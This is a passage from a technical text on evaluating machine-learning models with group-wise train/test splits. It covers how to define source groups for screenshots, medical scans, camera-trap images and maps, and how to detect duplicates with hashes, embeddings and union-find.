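The risk of underfitting depends on how many sources remain for training. Holding out a fifth of Apple's 4,068 apps leaves more than 3,200, and the held-out apps are unlikely to contain an essential kind of slider found nowhere else. With five patients, holding out one could easily remove the only example of something important. The activity data give an idea of how quickly this problem fades as sources are added. Error on new people fell from 27% with one training subject to 9% with 15, but only to about 7% with 29.

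Even when training on fewer sources lowers accuracy, the group-wise score is a fair measure of the model the developer tested. It is too low only as an estimate for a final model retrained on all the sources. To judge whether this matters, a developer can train on a quarter, a half and then all of the training sources, and test each model on the same held-out sources. If accuracy is still rising steeply when all the training sources are used, the final model will probably be more accurate than the tested one, and collecting more sources would improve it further.

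### Recognising a class or an individual

In some tasks, the model has to identify the source itself. In *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) audited the UCR archive, a collection of 128 datasets used to compare methods for classifying time series, such as heart traces and sensor readings. They distinguish class recognition, which assigns a category to subjects absent from the training data, from instance recognition, which identifies subjects included in it. A test set for class recognition therefore needs new subjects, while one for instance recognition needs new recordings of the same subjects.

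Whether a test set should contain only new sources depends on what the score is meant to estimate. Researchers recorded the airway pressure of 52 pigs to find out whether it could reveal internal bleeding before it became critical. That task is class recognition, and a fair test would use pigs that were absent from training. A data archive relabelled the recordings so that the task is to identify which pig produced each one. Whole pigs can't be held out for this second task, because a classifier can't name a pig that was never among its possible answers.

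Test recordings of a known subject should also come from a different session than the training recordings. Two of the archive's datasets come from the same measurements of muscle activity in five people's hands. In one, the task is to identify which of six grasps a person is making, yet all five people are in both the training and the test set. In the other, the task is to identify the person. The same people should be in both sets for this task, but each was recorded in a single session, and the archive shuffled the repetitions from that session between the two sets. A classifier could rely on something peculiar to the session, such as the exact position of the electrodes, and fail on recordings made another day.

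Swelam and colleagues found that 41 of the 128 test sets were not independent of their training sets. In 17 of these, at least one test series was an exact copy of a training series, and in the other 24 the sets shared a source in a way that didn't suit the task. Another 65 datasets lacked the information needed to check for independence.

The same contrast exists for screenshots. Finding the sliders in a screenshot is class recognition, while naming the app it comes from, perhaps to sort bug reports, is instance recognition. The orange slider track is a source fingerprint in both tasks. The slider detector has to work without it, but the app classifier can rely on it, so the app classifier's test set should contain known apps, preferably in later versions.

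Networks trained to recognise individual animals by their stripes, spots or scars may have to identify known animals in new images or deal with animals they have never seen. *WildlifeReID-10k* (2024), a collection of images for this task, notes that a fixed list of known animals suits farms and zoos, whereas in the wild there will be newborns and animals that nobody has photographed before. It also warns that a random split leaks even when every animal is meant to be known, because similar images from one encounter can end up in both the training and test sets.

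*ApexID* (2026), which trained re-identification networks on 132,533 images from 19 public datasets, has separate validation sets for the two situations. The first contains 28,070 images of animals that also appear in training, but these images come from different observation groups, such as another day or another sequence of photographs. Where dates allow, earlier groups go to training and later ones to validation. The second set contains 13,542 images of 1,671 animals that do not appear in training.

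The second set is possible because these networks don't choose from a fixed list of names. A network converts each photograph into a series of numbers, and software finds the labelled reference photograph with the closest numbers. An animal that wasn't in the training data can therefore still be matched to its reference photographs. In its main tests on four outside datasets, *ApexID* keeps the reference and test photographs of each animal in separate observation groups. Developers of such systems need to separate test photographs from both the training photographs and the reference photographs.

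### When holding out whole areas is too pessimistic

Mapmakers have had a similar dispute. Ecologists measure something, such as the mass of a forest's trees, at a few hundred places and train a model to predict it everywhere else from climate and satellite data. Nearby places are alike, so many researchers hold out whole blocks of territory for testing or leave a wide gap around each test point. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) argued in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that a finished map mostly covers places near a measurement, but a blocked test measures accuracy only in places far from one.

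They tested this on an area of 928 by 1,642 kilometres in the Amazon basin, treating an existing biomass map as the truth so that they could calculate the real error everywhere. They drew 500 training points, trained a model, estimated its error in several ways, and repeated this 500 times for each of three layouts. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased when the points were on a regular grid or scattered at random, but too optimistic when they were in clusters. Both spatial methods were too pessimistic in every layout, and the worse of the two excluded all training points within 350 kilometres of the test point.

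Wadoux and colleagues instead recommend drawing a fresh random sample from the whole area being mapped and checking the map there. Random sampling makes the estimate unbiased however similar neighbouring places are. For a screen reader, the equivalent would be to label a random sample of the screens that users open. The sample would include known and new apps in the right proportion, so there would be no need to estimate q, but collecting screens from people's phones raises privacy problems.

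Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran and extended the Amazon simulation in their reply, *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. They accept that blocking is too pessimistic for scattered points and that random folds are too optimistic for clustered ones. They propose making the test as hard as the real task. They measure the distance from every place on the map to the nearest training point, and choose folds so that the distances from test points to their nearest training points have about the same distribution. The resulting folds are close to random when the points are scattered and close to blocks when the prediction areas are distant. In the simulation, this method gave reliable estimates in every layout except one, where the model had to predict for a separate region with no training points.

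The objection that group splits are too pessimistic applies to images when a developer holds out more than the use requires. If a city wants to find new buildings across its whole territory and has labelled satellite patches scattered evenly over it, most of the remaining patches will have a labelled neighbour, so holding out entire districts would understate the model's accuracy. If the city next door wants to use the same model without labelling anything, holding out districts gives a more realistic estimate, though it may still be too high. Similarly, many apps use the standard slider supplied by the phone's operating system, and future apps will too, so a split that kept every app with that slider out of training would test a situation that the screen reader is unlikely to face.

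In the layout where their method failed, Linnenbrink and colleagues found that every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, overestimated accuracy, because no way of splitting the existing points could reproduce conditions that were absent from all of them. They recommend restricting both the predictions and the accuracy claim to places whose climate and other inputs resemble those in the training data. Similarly, testing a detector on held-out iPhone apps estimates its accuracy on new iPhone apps, but not on a car's touchscreen.

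## What counts as one source

Two screenshots can share a source at several levels. A frame from a screen recording belongs to one session and shows one screen of one app. The app comes from one software firm, uses one design toolkit and runs on one platform, such as an iPhone or a car's touchscreen. Similarly, a brain slice belongs to a scan, the scan to a patient and the patient to a hospital, while a satellite patch belongs to a scene and the scene to a region. A developer can group images at any of these levels, and the choice determines which claim the test score supports.

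| Source group | New in the test set | Possibly familiar from training |
|---|---|---|
| Recording session | The moment of capture | The same screen on another day |
| Screen | The screen | Other screens of the same app |
| App | The app | Other apps from the same firm or toolkit |
| Firm or toolkit | The design | The platform's standard controls |
| Platform | The platform | Conventions found everywhere, such as a magnifying glass for search |

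Images that share only a coarse level tend to be less alike. Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2022), in *Screen Correspondence*, tested methods for matching the buttons, text and icons in one screenshot to those in another. ORB, an older method that compares small patterns of pixels, had an F1 score of 0.59 on pairs of captures of the same screen, where 1 would mean that it found every true match and no false ones. On screens of the same type from different apps, such as two login screens, it scored only 0.20. The difference would probably have been larger if the researchers hadn't first removed the 281 of 888 same-screen pairs in which every element was in the same place.

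### A rule for choosing the level

Images should be grouped at the coarsest level at which the model is claimed to generalize. If Apple claims that its detector works in iPhone apps absent from its training data, the images should be grouped by app. If Apple trains only on iPhones and claims that the detector also works on Android, they should be grouped by platform. A claim about new patients requires a split by patient, and one about other hospitals requires a split by hospital.

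When groups are nested, holding out a coarse group also holds out everything inside it. If a patient is in the test set, so are all of that patient's scans and slices. If the split is by scan instead, scans of the same patient may end up in both the training and test sets.

A split that is coarser than the claim requires makes the score too pessimistic, as in the dispute over maps. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) gives the same warning about its software, which splits data, mainly molecules, by similarity.

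### How interface datasets are grouped

In *WebUI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected about 400,000 web pages and loaded each on up to six simulated devices: four sizes of desktop screen, a tablet and a phone. Screenshots of the same page show much the same content in different layouts. They grouped pages by domain name and then put 70% in training, 10% in validation and 20% in the test set, so all screenshots of a page are in the same set as the other pages of its website.

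A domain name is a convenient label for a website, but it can be too coarse or too fine. A blogging service may host thousands of unrelated sites under one domain, and splitting by domain needlessly keeps them all in the same set. A shop may use the same design under separate German and French domains, in which case splitting by domain can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set.

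*Screen Correspondence* splits its data by app. It divides 750,000 screenshots from 6,000 iPhone apps and 72,000 from 9,700 Android apps 70/15/15 within each collection, using the crawl identifier, which corresponds to the app. The system also includes an existing control detector, trained on Apple's earlier collection of 77,637 screens. The paper reports that the two collections share no samples, but both cover thousands of iPhone apps, and some apps may be in both. The detector could therefore have been trained on screens from a test app that was excluded from the rest of the system's training data. A developer who claims that an app is new to the system has to check the training data of every component.

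*UI Layers Group Detector* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) used designers' drafts instead of finished apps. The researchers cut each tall screen into overlapping squares so that every labelled box would appear whole in at least one, which means two squares can share pixels. They kept all the squares from a screen together, and all the screens from a design file, because screens from one design may have similar layouts. Their test measures performance on new design files. It would measure performance on new apps only if no app's designs were spread over several files.

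*GUI-Xplore* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains questions about 312 apps. People explored 105 of the apps by hand, and a program explored the other 207. The researchers reserved 21 of the 105 for testing, chosen to cover all six categories in the dataset, such as shopping, travel and news. A good score therefore supports claims about new apps in those categories. The model receives a video tour of each test app before it answers questions about it. This isn't leakage, because a finished assistant could explore an unfamiliar app in the same way.

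One dataset can support claims at two levels if the developer keeps a separate test set for each. *MAGNET* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, held out three whole categories of apps for testing, including weather and sports, and one app from each remaining category. The study could then measure performance on new apps in known categories separately from performance in new categories.

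### Templates, versions, embedded content and repeat scans

Suppose a firm sells the same bus-timetable app to fifty towns and changes only the name and logo. A split by app will put some of these copies in the training set and others in the test set. This is fair if the claim is about new apps in general and copies are about as common in the dataset as in the app store, because future apps will include copies too. If the claim is about unfamiliar designs, all fifty copies belong in one group. Tran and colleagues wanted to measure how agents cope with different interfaces, so they left out near-duplicates, because near-duplicates add test runs without adding variety.

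An old and a new version of an app belong in the same group if the claim is about apps the model hasn't seen, even when an update has changed most of the interface. In *TransBench*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared 20 pairs of screenshots from old and new Android versions of Chinese apps and found that only 29.6% of the elements were unchanged and 30.8% had been added. After they trained a model on 5,000 examples from the old versions, its accuracy at locating the element that an instruction refers to rose from 81.4% to 88.4% on the new versions. Accuracy also rose from 80.2% to 87.5% on 271 elements that the updates had added, so the model improved even on elements it hadn't seen in the old versions.

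Part of that gain probably came from learning the task in general, since a model trained on 18 of the apps also improved on other apps. The experiment can't show how much came from knowing the old version. Keeping all versions of an app in the same set avoids this uncertainty. If the claim is about future versions of a known app, as in the bank's case, the old versions should be in the training set and the new ones in the test set.

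Web pages often embed material from other sites. A news article may contain a video player from one company, a map from another and a cookie notice that thousands of sites use. If the test is meant to measure performance on new websites, it is right to group pages by their own domain and ignore embedded material, because new websites will contain the same players and maps. But if it is meant to measure performance on unfamiliar video players, each player is also a source, and no page that contains a test player can be in the training set.

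A patient may have two scans of the same tumour, taken a month apart or with different settings, and an archive may file them under separate numbers. Both scans belong in one group if the results are meant to apply to new patients. Grouping by scan number would be too fine because it could separate them. *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* (2024) documents the same mistake in biology. Researchers who study how proteins bind to each other often split their data by entry in a public database, but different entries can describe nearly identical pairs of proteins. In samples of about 50,000 interactions, splitting by individual interaction produced 86% leakage, and splitting by entry still produced 65%.

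### Images with more than one source

Suppose a desktop screenshot shows a mail program next to a web browser. If all screenshots of the mail program must be in the test set, this one goes there. If all screenshots of the browser must also be in one set, they go in the test set too, along with every screenshot of any app that appears beside the browser.

The resulting groups are easiest to define as the connected components of a graph. Each image and each source is a node, and an edge joins each image to each of its sources. A connected component consists of all the nodes that can be reached from one another along the edges. A strict group-wise split puts an image and all its sources in the same set, so any two nodes joined by an edge, or by a chain of edges, must be in the same set. Each component therefore has to stay whole. Keeping components whole is also enough to avoid dividing a source,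 because all of a source's images are in its component. The components are therefore the smallest groups that a strict split can use.

These groups can become enormous. Take 4,000 apps and let every screenshot show two of them, picked at random. According to a standard result about random graphs, once there are more than 2,000 screenshots, one component starts to take in a substantial share of the apps. With 4,000 screenshots, the share S satisfies

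S = 1 − e^(−2S),

which gives about 80% of the apps. That component also contains about 96% of the screenshots, so an 80/20 split is impossible.

A popular source makes groups merge faster. If a file manager appears in half of all screenshots, those screenshots form a single group, which also takes in every other screenshot of any app that appears beside the file manager. Adding more kinds of source has a similar effect. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* (2026) cites a study of drugs and their target proteins in which combining several kinds of relation produced a component too large for a clean split. The audit compares the combined graph with the graph for each kind of link alone. A developer who groups by both app and software firm could make the same comparison to see whether the apps were already connected before the firms were added.

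When one component is large but others remain, the developer can put the large one in training. *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026), which links songs to the recordings they borrow from, assigned 37 complex components to training and divided the rest at random. The test set then contains only simpler components, which may not be typical. For desktop screenshots, it might mostly show apps that people use without other apps open.

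In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) cut large components into smaller ones. They link similar biological molecules and warn that a single component may contain the entire dataset. They use an algorithm to find densely connected clusters, assign each cluster to a set, and then delete every training item that still has a link to a test item. They delete few items if the clusters have few links between them. The file manager would break that condition. If it appeared in both the training and test sets, the developer would have to delete every training screenshot that showed it.

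### Reserving a few sources

This problem arises with the 1.2 million screenshots of Linux desktops in *DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026). The software opens real applications in various arrangements, called scenes, then clicks on things and records the results. There are only 19 apps, and 90.9% of the screenshots record at least two of them. Since the apps can form only 171 pairs and there are about 324,000 scenes, shared screenshots almost certainly link all the apps into a single component.

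The researchers dropped the requirement that each app appear in only one set. They kept all the screenshots of a scene together and reserved three apps for testing: a system monitor, a text editor and a tool for compressed files. Any scene that includes one of these apps goes to a test set, even if some of its screenshots don't show the app. The reserved apps therefore never appear in training, while the other 16 can appear in both training and test sets.

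A test scene may show the system monitor beside a browser that was in the training data. If an instruction refers to a button in the browser, a correct answer is only weak evidence that the model can handle new apps. The test set for reserved apps has 0.69 instructions per recorded click, close to the 0.70 to 0.73 in the other test sets, which suggests that Gurbuz and colleagues also kept instructions for apps in the training data. A stricter score would count only buttons in reserved apps, which is possible because the dataset records which app each element belongs to.

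Reserving an app also removes all its scenes from training, so the amount of training data lost depends on how common the app is. The three reserved apps are about a sixth of the 19, but their scenes contain only 3.6% of the screenshots. Reserving the file manager from the earlier example would remove half the collection from training. *GUIOdyssey* (2024), a dataset of phone tasks that often involve several apps, sorts the apps into 25 classes and reserves a few of the rarest from each. It moves every task that uses a reserved app, about 15% of the total, to the test set. Choosing rare apps preserves training data, but the score then describes performance on rarely used apps, which may be harder or easier than popular ones.

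### Apps and themes as crossed factors

Gurbuz and colleagues also held out one visual theme and one screen resolution. Apps and themes are crossed factors, meaning that any app can appear in any theme. Holding out an app therefore doesn't hold out a theme, whereas holding out a patient does hold out that patient's scans. The system monitor may be new to the model and still have buttons that look the same as those of a training app in the same theme.

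Suppose a developer reserves apps that account for 20% of the images and themes that also account for 20%, and apps and themes occur independently. The collection then has four parts.

| | Known theme | Reserved theme |
|---|---|---|
| Known app | 64%, for training | 16%, tests new themes |
| Reserved app | 16%, tests new apps | 4%, tests both at once |

Only the 4% can test a claim that the model works when both the app and the theme are new. The two 16% parts can't be in training, because each contains either reserved apps or reserved themes. They can't be in this test set either, because one of the two factors is familiar. A developer who wants 20% of the images in the test set would have to reserve about 45% of the apps and 45% of the themes, which leaves 31% of the images for training and discards 49%.

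Joeres and colleagues accept this loss when splitting data on how strongly drugs bind to proteins. Their software assigns drugs and proteins to sets separately and discards any pair whose members end up in different sets. In a collection of 15,477 drugs and 12,718 proteins, models did substantially worse when neither the drug nor the protein resembled anything in training than under any other split the team tested. Good results on new drugs and on new proteins separately are therefore weak evidence that a model will do well when both are new.

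Discarding is unnecessary if the developer reports the parts separately, since each 16% part is a valid test of one factor. DeskForge has separate test sets for reserved apps, the reserved theme and the reserved resolution. A scene that qualifies for more than one set goes to the app set if it has a reserved app, and otherwise to the theme set, so only the resolution set changes a single factor. The app set can include the reserved theme and resolution, so a low score there may not be due to the apps alone.

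Four of DeskForge's seven themes imitate macOS and use the same icons and cursors. Quartz Night Nord, the theme reserved for testing, appears to be one of them. If so, the test measures how well the model handles a new variant of a known style. Measuring how well it handles an unfamiliar style would require reserving all four themes.

Medical images can have crossed factors too. If a laboratory scans every tissue sample on two machines, a test of new patients on a new machine has to exclude the training patients' scans from that machine. The test patients' scans from the old machine can't be used for training either, but the laboratory can use them to compare the model's accuracy on the two machines, since both sets of scans show the same tissue from patients who weren't in the training set.

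## Finding the groups when the source is not recorded

Splitting screenshots by app is easy when every file is labeled with the app's name. Many collections have lost that information because someone scraped the images from the web, renamed the files or merged several older datasets. The developer then has to reconstruct the groups from the images themselves and any clues left in the filenames.

Comparing the images reveals only which ones look alike. This is enough to find copies and bursts, but the login and map screens of a bus app may look less alike than the login screens of two unrelated apps. Recorded clues about the source are therefore worth recovering first, even if they cover only part of the collection.

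### Hashes and embeddings

A content hash is a short code computed from a file's bytes. Identical files always get the same code and different files almost never do, so a developer can find exact copies by looking for repeated codes. Exact copies can be very common. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), which studies product photographs scraped from the web, reports that a random split of the filenames left 60.5% of test images with a pixel-identical copy in the training set.

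Hashing the decoded pixels, which are what the model receives, finds copies that hashing the files misses. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited collections of programs converted into pictures, usually with one pixel for each byte or few bytes of code. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate are different files, but their code produces the same picture. In one collection, no two apps had the same file hash, yet 14.9% of the test pictures were identical to a training picture. Hashing the pixels would also match two screenshot files that differ only in the capture date stored with the image.

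Even a pixel hash changes completely when a website re-saves a photograph at lower quality. A perceptual hash changes little, because it records only the coarse pattern of light and dark. One version, dHash, shrinks the image to nine by eight grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than its right-hand neighbour. Eight comparisons in each of eight rows give 64 bits. Another, pHash, shrinks the image to 32 by 32 grey pixels, breaks it down into wave patterns, keeps the 64 coarsest, and records whether the strength of each is above the median.

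The Hamming distance between two hashes is the number of bits in which they differ. *MONET* (2026), a large image collection deduplicated with pHash, reports that matches at up to 2 bits are visually indistinguishable copies, while matches at 4 bits show the same image with slight changes in resolution or colour. Larger distances start to include unrelated images with a similar layout. pHash can still match copies after resizing, mild compression or small overlays, but not after flips, crops or colour shifts.

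Perceptual hashes work badly when every image has the same layout. Vangala and colleagues tried dHash with a limit of 5 bits on a control collection of chest X-rays, and it flagged 93% of the test images as leaked. Chest X-rays all show two dark lungs in about the same place, and the hash records little else. The researchers used the correlation between images instead.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image, and images with similar content tend to get similar lists. If e_i and e_j are the embeddings of two images, their cosine similarity is

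cos(e_i, e_j) = (e_i · e_j) / (|e_i| |e_j|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *MONET* uses an embedding in a second pass to find the flipped, cropped and watermarked copies that pHash misses. But an embedding may also give a high similarity to two different badgers in two similar woods. The right cutoff depends on the network, so a developer can't simply copy one from another project.

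### Joining pairs into groups

Comparing hashes or embeddings links images in pairs, but a split needs whole groups. The union-find algorithm builds groups from the pairs. Each image starts in its own group, as that group's representative, or root. For each linked pair, the program looks up both roots and, if they differ, merges the two groups under one of them. The finished groups are the connected components of the graph of links, so the order of the pairs doesn't affect them. *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset* (2017) applies union-find to medical notes.

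Chaining is the merging of unlike images through a series of similar ones. Suppose a developer links images whose hashes differ by at most 2 bits. Photograph B differs from photograph A in 2 bits, C differs from B in 2 other bits, and D differs from C in 2 more. Union-find links A to B, B to C and C to D, which puts all four in one group, even though A and D differ in 6 bits and would not have been linked directly.

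Chaining is often what a developer wants. If the four photographs are frames from one burst, with a badger entering on the left in A and leaving on the right in D, they belong together even if A and D look very different. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for methods of cleaning image data, uses consecutive video frames to argue that it is generally better to merge groups based on their two most similar members. *Evolution of a Web-Scale Near Duplicate Image Detection System* (2022) describes a case where chaining is less welcome, in which a picture of a cat turns into a dog through a series of tiny changes. Each image is a near-duplicate of the one before it, so there is no obvious place to split the series.

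A missed link can cause leakage, whereas a false link only makes a group larger than necessary. That does little harm until the group is too big to assign to one set, so it makes sense to link images even when the match is uncertain, while monitoring the size of the largest group.

### The camera-trap archive

Fergus had to group 48,364 British camera-trap images collected over a decade from many sites. He first recovered capture identifiers from the original filenames. Some filenames contained a code for the event that triggered the camera. Others contained a memory-card number and a frame counter, and he grouped these images into blocks of ten consecutive frames. Others contained a site or camera name and a time, and he grouped these into ten-minute intervals. The identifiers covered only 38% of the images. They can split a burst between two groups, for example when a badger arrives just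 before one ten-minute interval ends and stays into the next.

For the remaining images, and for bursts that the identifiers had divided, Fergus compared every image with every other, which is about 1.2 billion pairs. He linked images i and j if they shared a capture identifier or if

cos(e_i, e_j) ≥ 0.92, or [d_H(h_i, h_j) ≤ 2 and cos(e_i, e_j) ≥ 0.80],

where e is an embedding of the whole image, h is its 64-bit dHash and d_H is the Hamming distance. A very high cosine similarity is enough for a link, but a close hash match counts only if the embeddings also agree reasonably well.

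Fergus added the 0.80 condition because night images and over-exposed frames were chaining unrelated images together. In a badly over-exposed frame, nearly every pixel is equally white, so dHash produces much the same hash whatever the camera was pointing at. One such frame can link to hundreds of others. Their embeddings often still differ, so requiring both the hash and the embedding to match removes many of the false links without lowering the hash limit for normal images.

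Union-find produced 27,357 groups. Of these, 24,321 were single images, and the other 3,036 averaged about eight images each. Fergus split the archive by group and then audited the split. No held-out image had a cosine similarity of 0.92 or more to any training image, and none had a nearest training image by dHash that was within 2 bits and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The audit was a useful check for programming errors, but a correctly implemented split was almost certain to pass, because the link rule would have put any such pair in the same group.

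The audit also found that 16 to 18% of held-out images had the same camera framing as a training image, meaning that the same fixed camera had photographed a different animal at a different time. The split therefore tests whether the classifier can handle new animal visits, but not new cameras. To test it on new cameras, Fergus would have needed a camera identifier for every image, or a way to compare the backgrounds while ignoring the animals.

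### Grouping around fixed centres

Chaining caused more trouble in the collection of data-centre hardware images that Lobandi and colleagues assembled. They first grouped their 762,129 images by following every chain of hash matches, which put 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds, a tenth of the collection, into one group. That group included many unrelated products.

This happens because many catalogue photographs have similar layouts. A dark rectangle in the middle of a white page gives a similar hash whether it is a hard drive or a power supply, and among thousands of such photographs there is nearly always another one whose hash differs by only a few bits. If every bit of a 64-bit hash were a coin toss, two hashes would differ by at most 6 bits about once in 220 billion pairs, and the whole collection would contain only one or two such pairs.

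Lobandi and colleagues replaced chaining with fixed centres. Their program processes originals before altered copies and larger images before smaller ones. An image that has no group yet becomes a centre, and every ungrouped image whose hash is within 6 bits of its own joins its group. The new members can't bring in further images. This produced 389,169 groups, the largest with 943 images.

The method can separate near-duplicates. In the four-image example, with its limit of 2 bits, A becomes a centre and its group includes B but not C. C then becomes a centre, and its group includes D. B and C differ by only 2 bits, yet one can go to the training set and the other to the test set. If the program had started with B, it would have grouped A, B and C and left D in a group by itself. Lobandi and colleagues' leakage rate of zero therefore doesn't rule out near-duplicates split between the training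 and test sets.

Developers can also limit chaining by cutting groups after they form or by lowering the threshold. The web-scale system mentioned above follows all the chains, then cuts groups that seem to have merged by mistake. In *Scoring, Not Learning*, the largest group had 131 images at a threshold of 2 bits, the same as with exact duplicates alone, but 617 at 6 bits. The researchers kept the threshold at 2 bits. To check what this missed, they examined additional pairs at 4 bits and found 49 near-identical pairs with one image in training and one in the test set, affecting at most 0.9% of the test images.

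| Method | What it can miss | What it can join by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded identifier | Images without one, or one source under two names | Unrelated images under a shared name |
| File or pixel hash | Any copy that someone resized or compressed | Practically nothing |
| Perceptual hash | Flips, crops, different views of one source | Dark frames, white backgrounds, medical scans |
| Embedding | Different content from one source | Similar subjects from different sources |
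| Union-find | Only what the links miss | Unlike images at the two ends of a chain |
| Fixed centres | Close pairs with different centres | Images that only resemble the centre in layout |

### Combining several clues

Most image collections from the web retain some information about their origin, even if no single field identifies the source. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*, collected 467 photographs to test whether models can distinguish manual wheelchairs from powered ones. They gave each photograph a composite group key made from its uploader, source page, Flickr photo number, capture burst, title series and near-duplicate cluster. They formed the clusters using both a perceptual hash and an embedding. The photographs fell into 192 groups, which the researchers divided between validation and test.

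A composite key works best when a match on any one part is enough to link two images, because each part can find links the others miss. Photographs of one wheelchair from the front and the side may look too different for any similarity measure to match, but they may have the same uploader or consecutive titles. If someone else has copied one of them to another website, the uploader and page will differ, and only the image content will link the copy to the original. If every part had to match, adding parts would make the groups smaller and leave more related images split between the training and test sets.

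Linking on any match also adds chances for error. For example, one uploader may be a press agency with thousands of unrelated photographs. *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora* cites a warning from record-matching research that a false match from one clue can spread through links from other clues. Groups can also become large. *HistGramBench* (2026), a collection of diagrams from old mathematics books, links two works if they have the same author and title or contain near-identical diagrams, such as a reprinted plate. Its 2,507 test diagrams form 87 groups, the largest of which has 669 diagrams.

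Sometimes nothing indicates the source. Criminals build many fake login pages from ready-made packages called phishing kits, and pages from one kit form a source group, but nobody records which kit a page came from. In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) trained on older pages and tested on later ones, and dropped every test page whose code was too similar to that of any training page. Their data are text, but the method would work for images too. It doesn't form groups, so chaining can't occur. However, criminals will keep using old kits, so a detector in use will receive more pages similar to its training pages than this test contains.

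Deleting similar images from the training set avoids that problem but can remove much of the data. *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* (2026) used images from a robot that films the inside of pipes and produces many similar frames. After an image-wise split, the researchers removed training images that resembled test images, which shrank the training set from 8,561 images to 2,922. If they had been able to group the images by pipe before splitting, they could probably have kept most of them.

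### Overlap from outside the split

Even a carefully grouped collection can contain copies made before the developer received it. Many public datasets include augmented images, which are flipped, rotated or recoloured versions of the originals, added to increase variety. Lobandi and colleagues examined nine public collections of electronic waste images and found that 42% of the images were exact or augmented copies of others in the same collection. The largest collection had 29,120 images, of which 25,480 were copies, an average of eight versions of each image including the original.

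Perceptual hashes tend to miss flips and strong colour changes. If the filenames show which original a copy came from, the developer should use them to put all versions in one group, as Lobandi and colleagues did for most of their images. Developers who make their own augmented images can avoid the problem by splitting the dataset first and then altering only the training images.

Pooling several public collections creates a similar problem, because people copy images from one collection to another. In the nine collections of electronic waste, 49% of the unique images had a near-duplicate in a different collection, mostly because three of the collections were versions or re-uploads of one another. *FecalFed* (2026), which pools photographs of poultry droppings for diagnosing disease, found that 77.4% of the images from one website were smaller copies of photographs on another. Of 16,513 images,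 7,743 were duplicates, and in 19 cases the copies had different disease labels. Training on one such collection and testing on another may therefore use the same photographs, even though the collections appear to be separate sources.

Fergus met this problem with a test set he had believed to be separate. It contained 21,640 images from MammalWeb, a British project in which volunteers share their camera-trap images. He had named every file in his own archive by its content hash, so he could easily check for copies. He found that 1,039 of the test images (4.8%) were already in the archive, 954 of them in the training set. They came from 25 of the project's 51 identified contributors.

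He removed every test sequence that contained a copy, which left 20,212 images. The accuracy of his first classifier fell from 89.4% to 88.8%. The accuracy of SpeciesNet, which he had not trained, also fell, from 60.5% to 59.0%, so the first drop isn't good evidence of leakage. Most of the copies showed pheasants or badgers, and the removed images may have been easier for both models.

Some of the images left after removing the copies probably came from cameras that had also supplied training images, and the hash check could not find resized or compressed copies. Fergus therefore also reported results for a stricter set of 1,850 images from the 26 contributors with no known overlap.

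### When a pretrained model has seen the test sources

Most developers take a network pretrained on a large general collection and train it further on their own images. Their split controls only which images are used in this further training. If Apple held out a popular bus app but started from a network pretrained on web images, that network might already have been trained on dozens of the app's screenshots.

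*FineVision* (2025), which introduces a training collection for models that answer questions about images, found that 2.15 to 3.05% of the images in other open training collections also appeared in common test sets. Average scores fell by 2.7 to 3.7 percentage points when the models were retrained without those images. The score of the model trained on FineVision fell by 1.6 points, although the collection was meant to exclude test images.

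Source-level overlap is harder to measure. Xu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks*, compared test images with a public pretraining collection. With one embedding network, 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE-En test set had an extremely close neighbour in that collection, but with another network only 4.2% did. Xu interprets the matches as a sign that the two collections share sources, rather than as proof that they contain the same images. This comparison is impossible when a model's training data are secret.

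Grouping can't fix leakage from pretraining, because moving images between the developer's own sets doesn't change what the network has already learnt. The harm is greater if the network was pretrained on labelled copies of the test images, because the detector can then recall the position of a slider. Pretraining without labels can make an app's style familiar but can't provide that position. The developer can choose a network with published training data and exclude from the test set any source that appears in that data, or collect test images from sources that appeared after the network was trained, such as newly released apps.

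As with the bank's detector, the score may still be right if the finished product will use the same network on the same apps.

### Auditing the finished split

Once the split is complete, the developer should find the most similar training image for every test image, sort these pairs by similarity and look at them, starting with the closest. Some will be obvious copies. Further down the list, the pairs will start to show different apps or patients, and the threshold should be roughly there. It also helps to check pairs on both sides of the threshold, and to check the largest groups, because looking at the group of 76,558 white-background photographs would have shown that something was wrong.

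Counting matches at several thresholds also helps. In one of the brain-tumour collections, Vangala and colleagues found 460 test images that matched a training image at a correlation threshold of 0.98, and 432 at 0.995. The small difference suggests that most of the matches are real copies. With a badly chosen threshold, a slight adjustment can add or remove thousands of pairs.

Larson and Leach checked their 4-bit limit against information that the hash didn't use. If the hash had been matching unrelated programs, many matched pairs would have had different labels. On five of seven collections, at most 0.15% of matched pairs had different labels, compared with at least half of random pairs. They also compared the original program files in one collection, using a score that is lower for more similar files. The median score was 4 for pairs whose hashes differed by 1 to 4 bits, and 280 for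 other pairs from the same malware family. Checking groups against separate information in this way is more convincing than repeating the rule that made them.

The matching software can also be faulty. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, audited 117,546 plant photographs and found that one of their tests for near-duplicates could produce impossible scores. They corrected the test, re-examined all 2,031 pairs that depended on it, and rejected 99 of them. In total they found 8,672 duplicate pairs, 3,233 of which crossed the dataset's original split.

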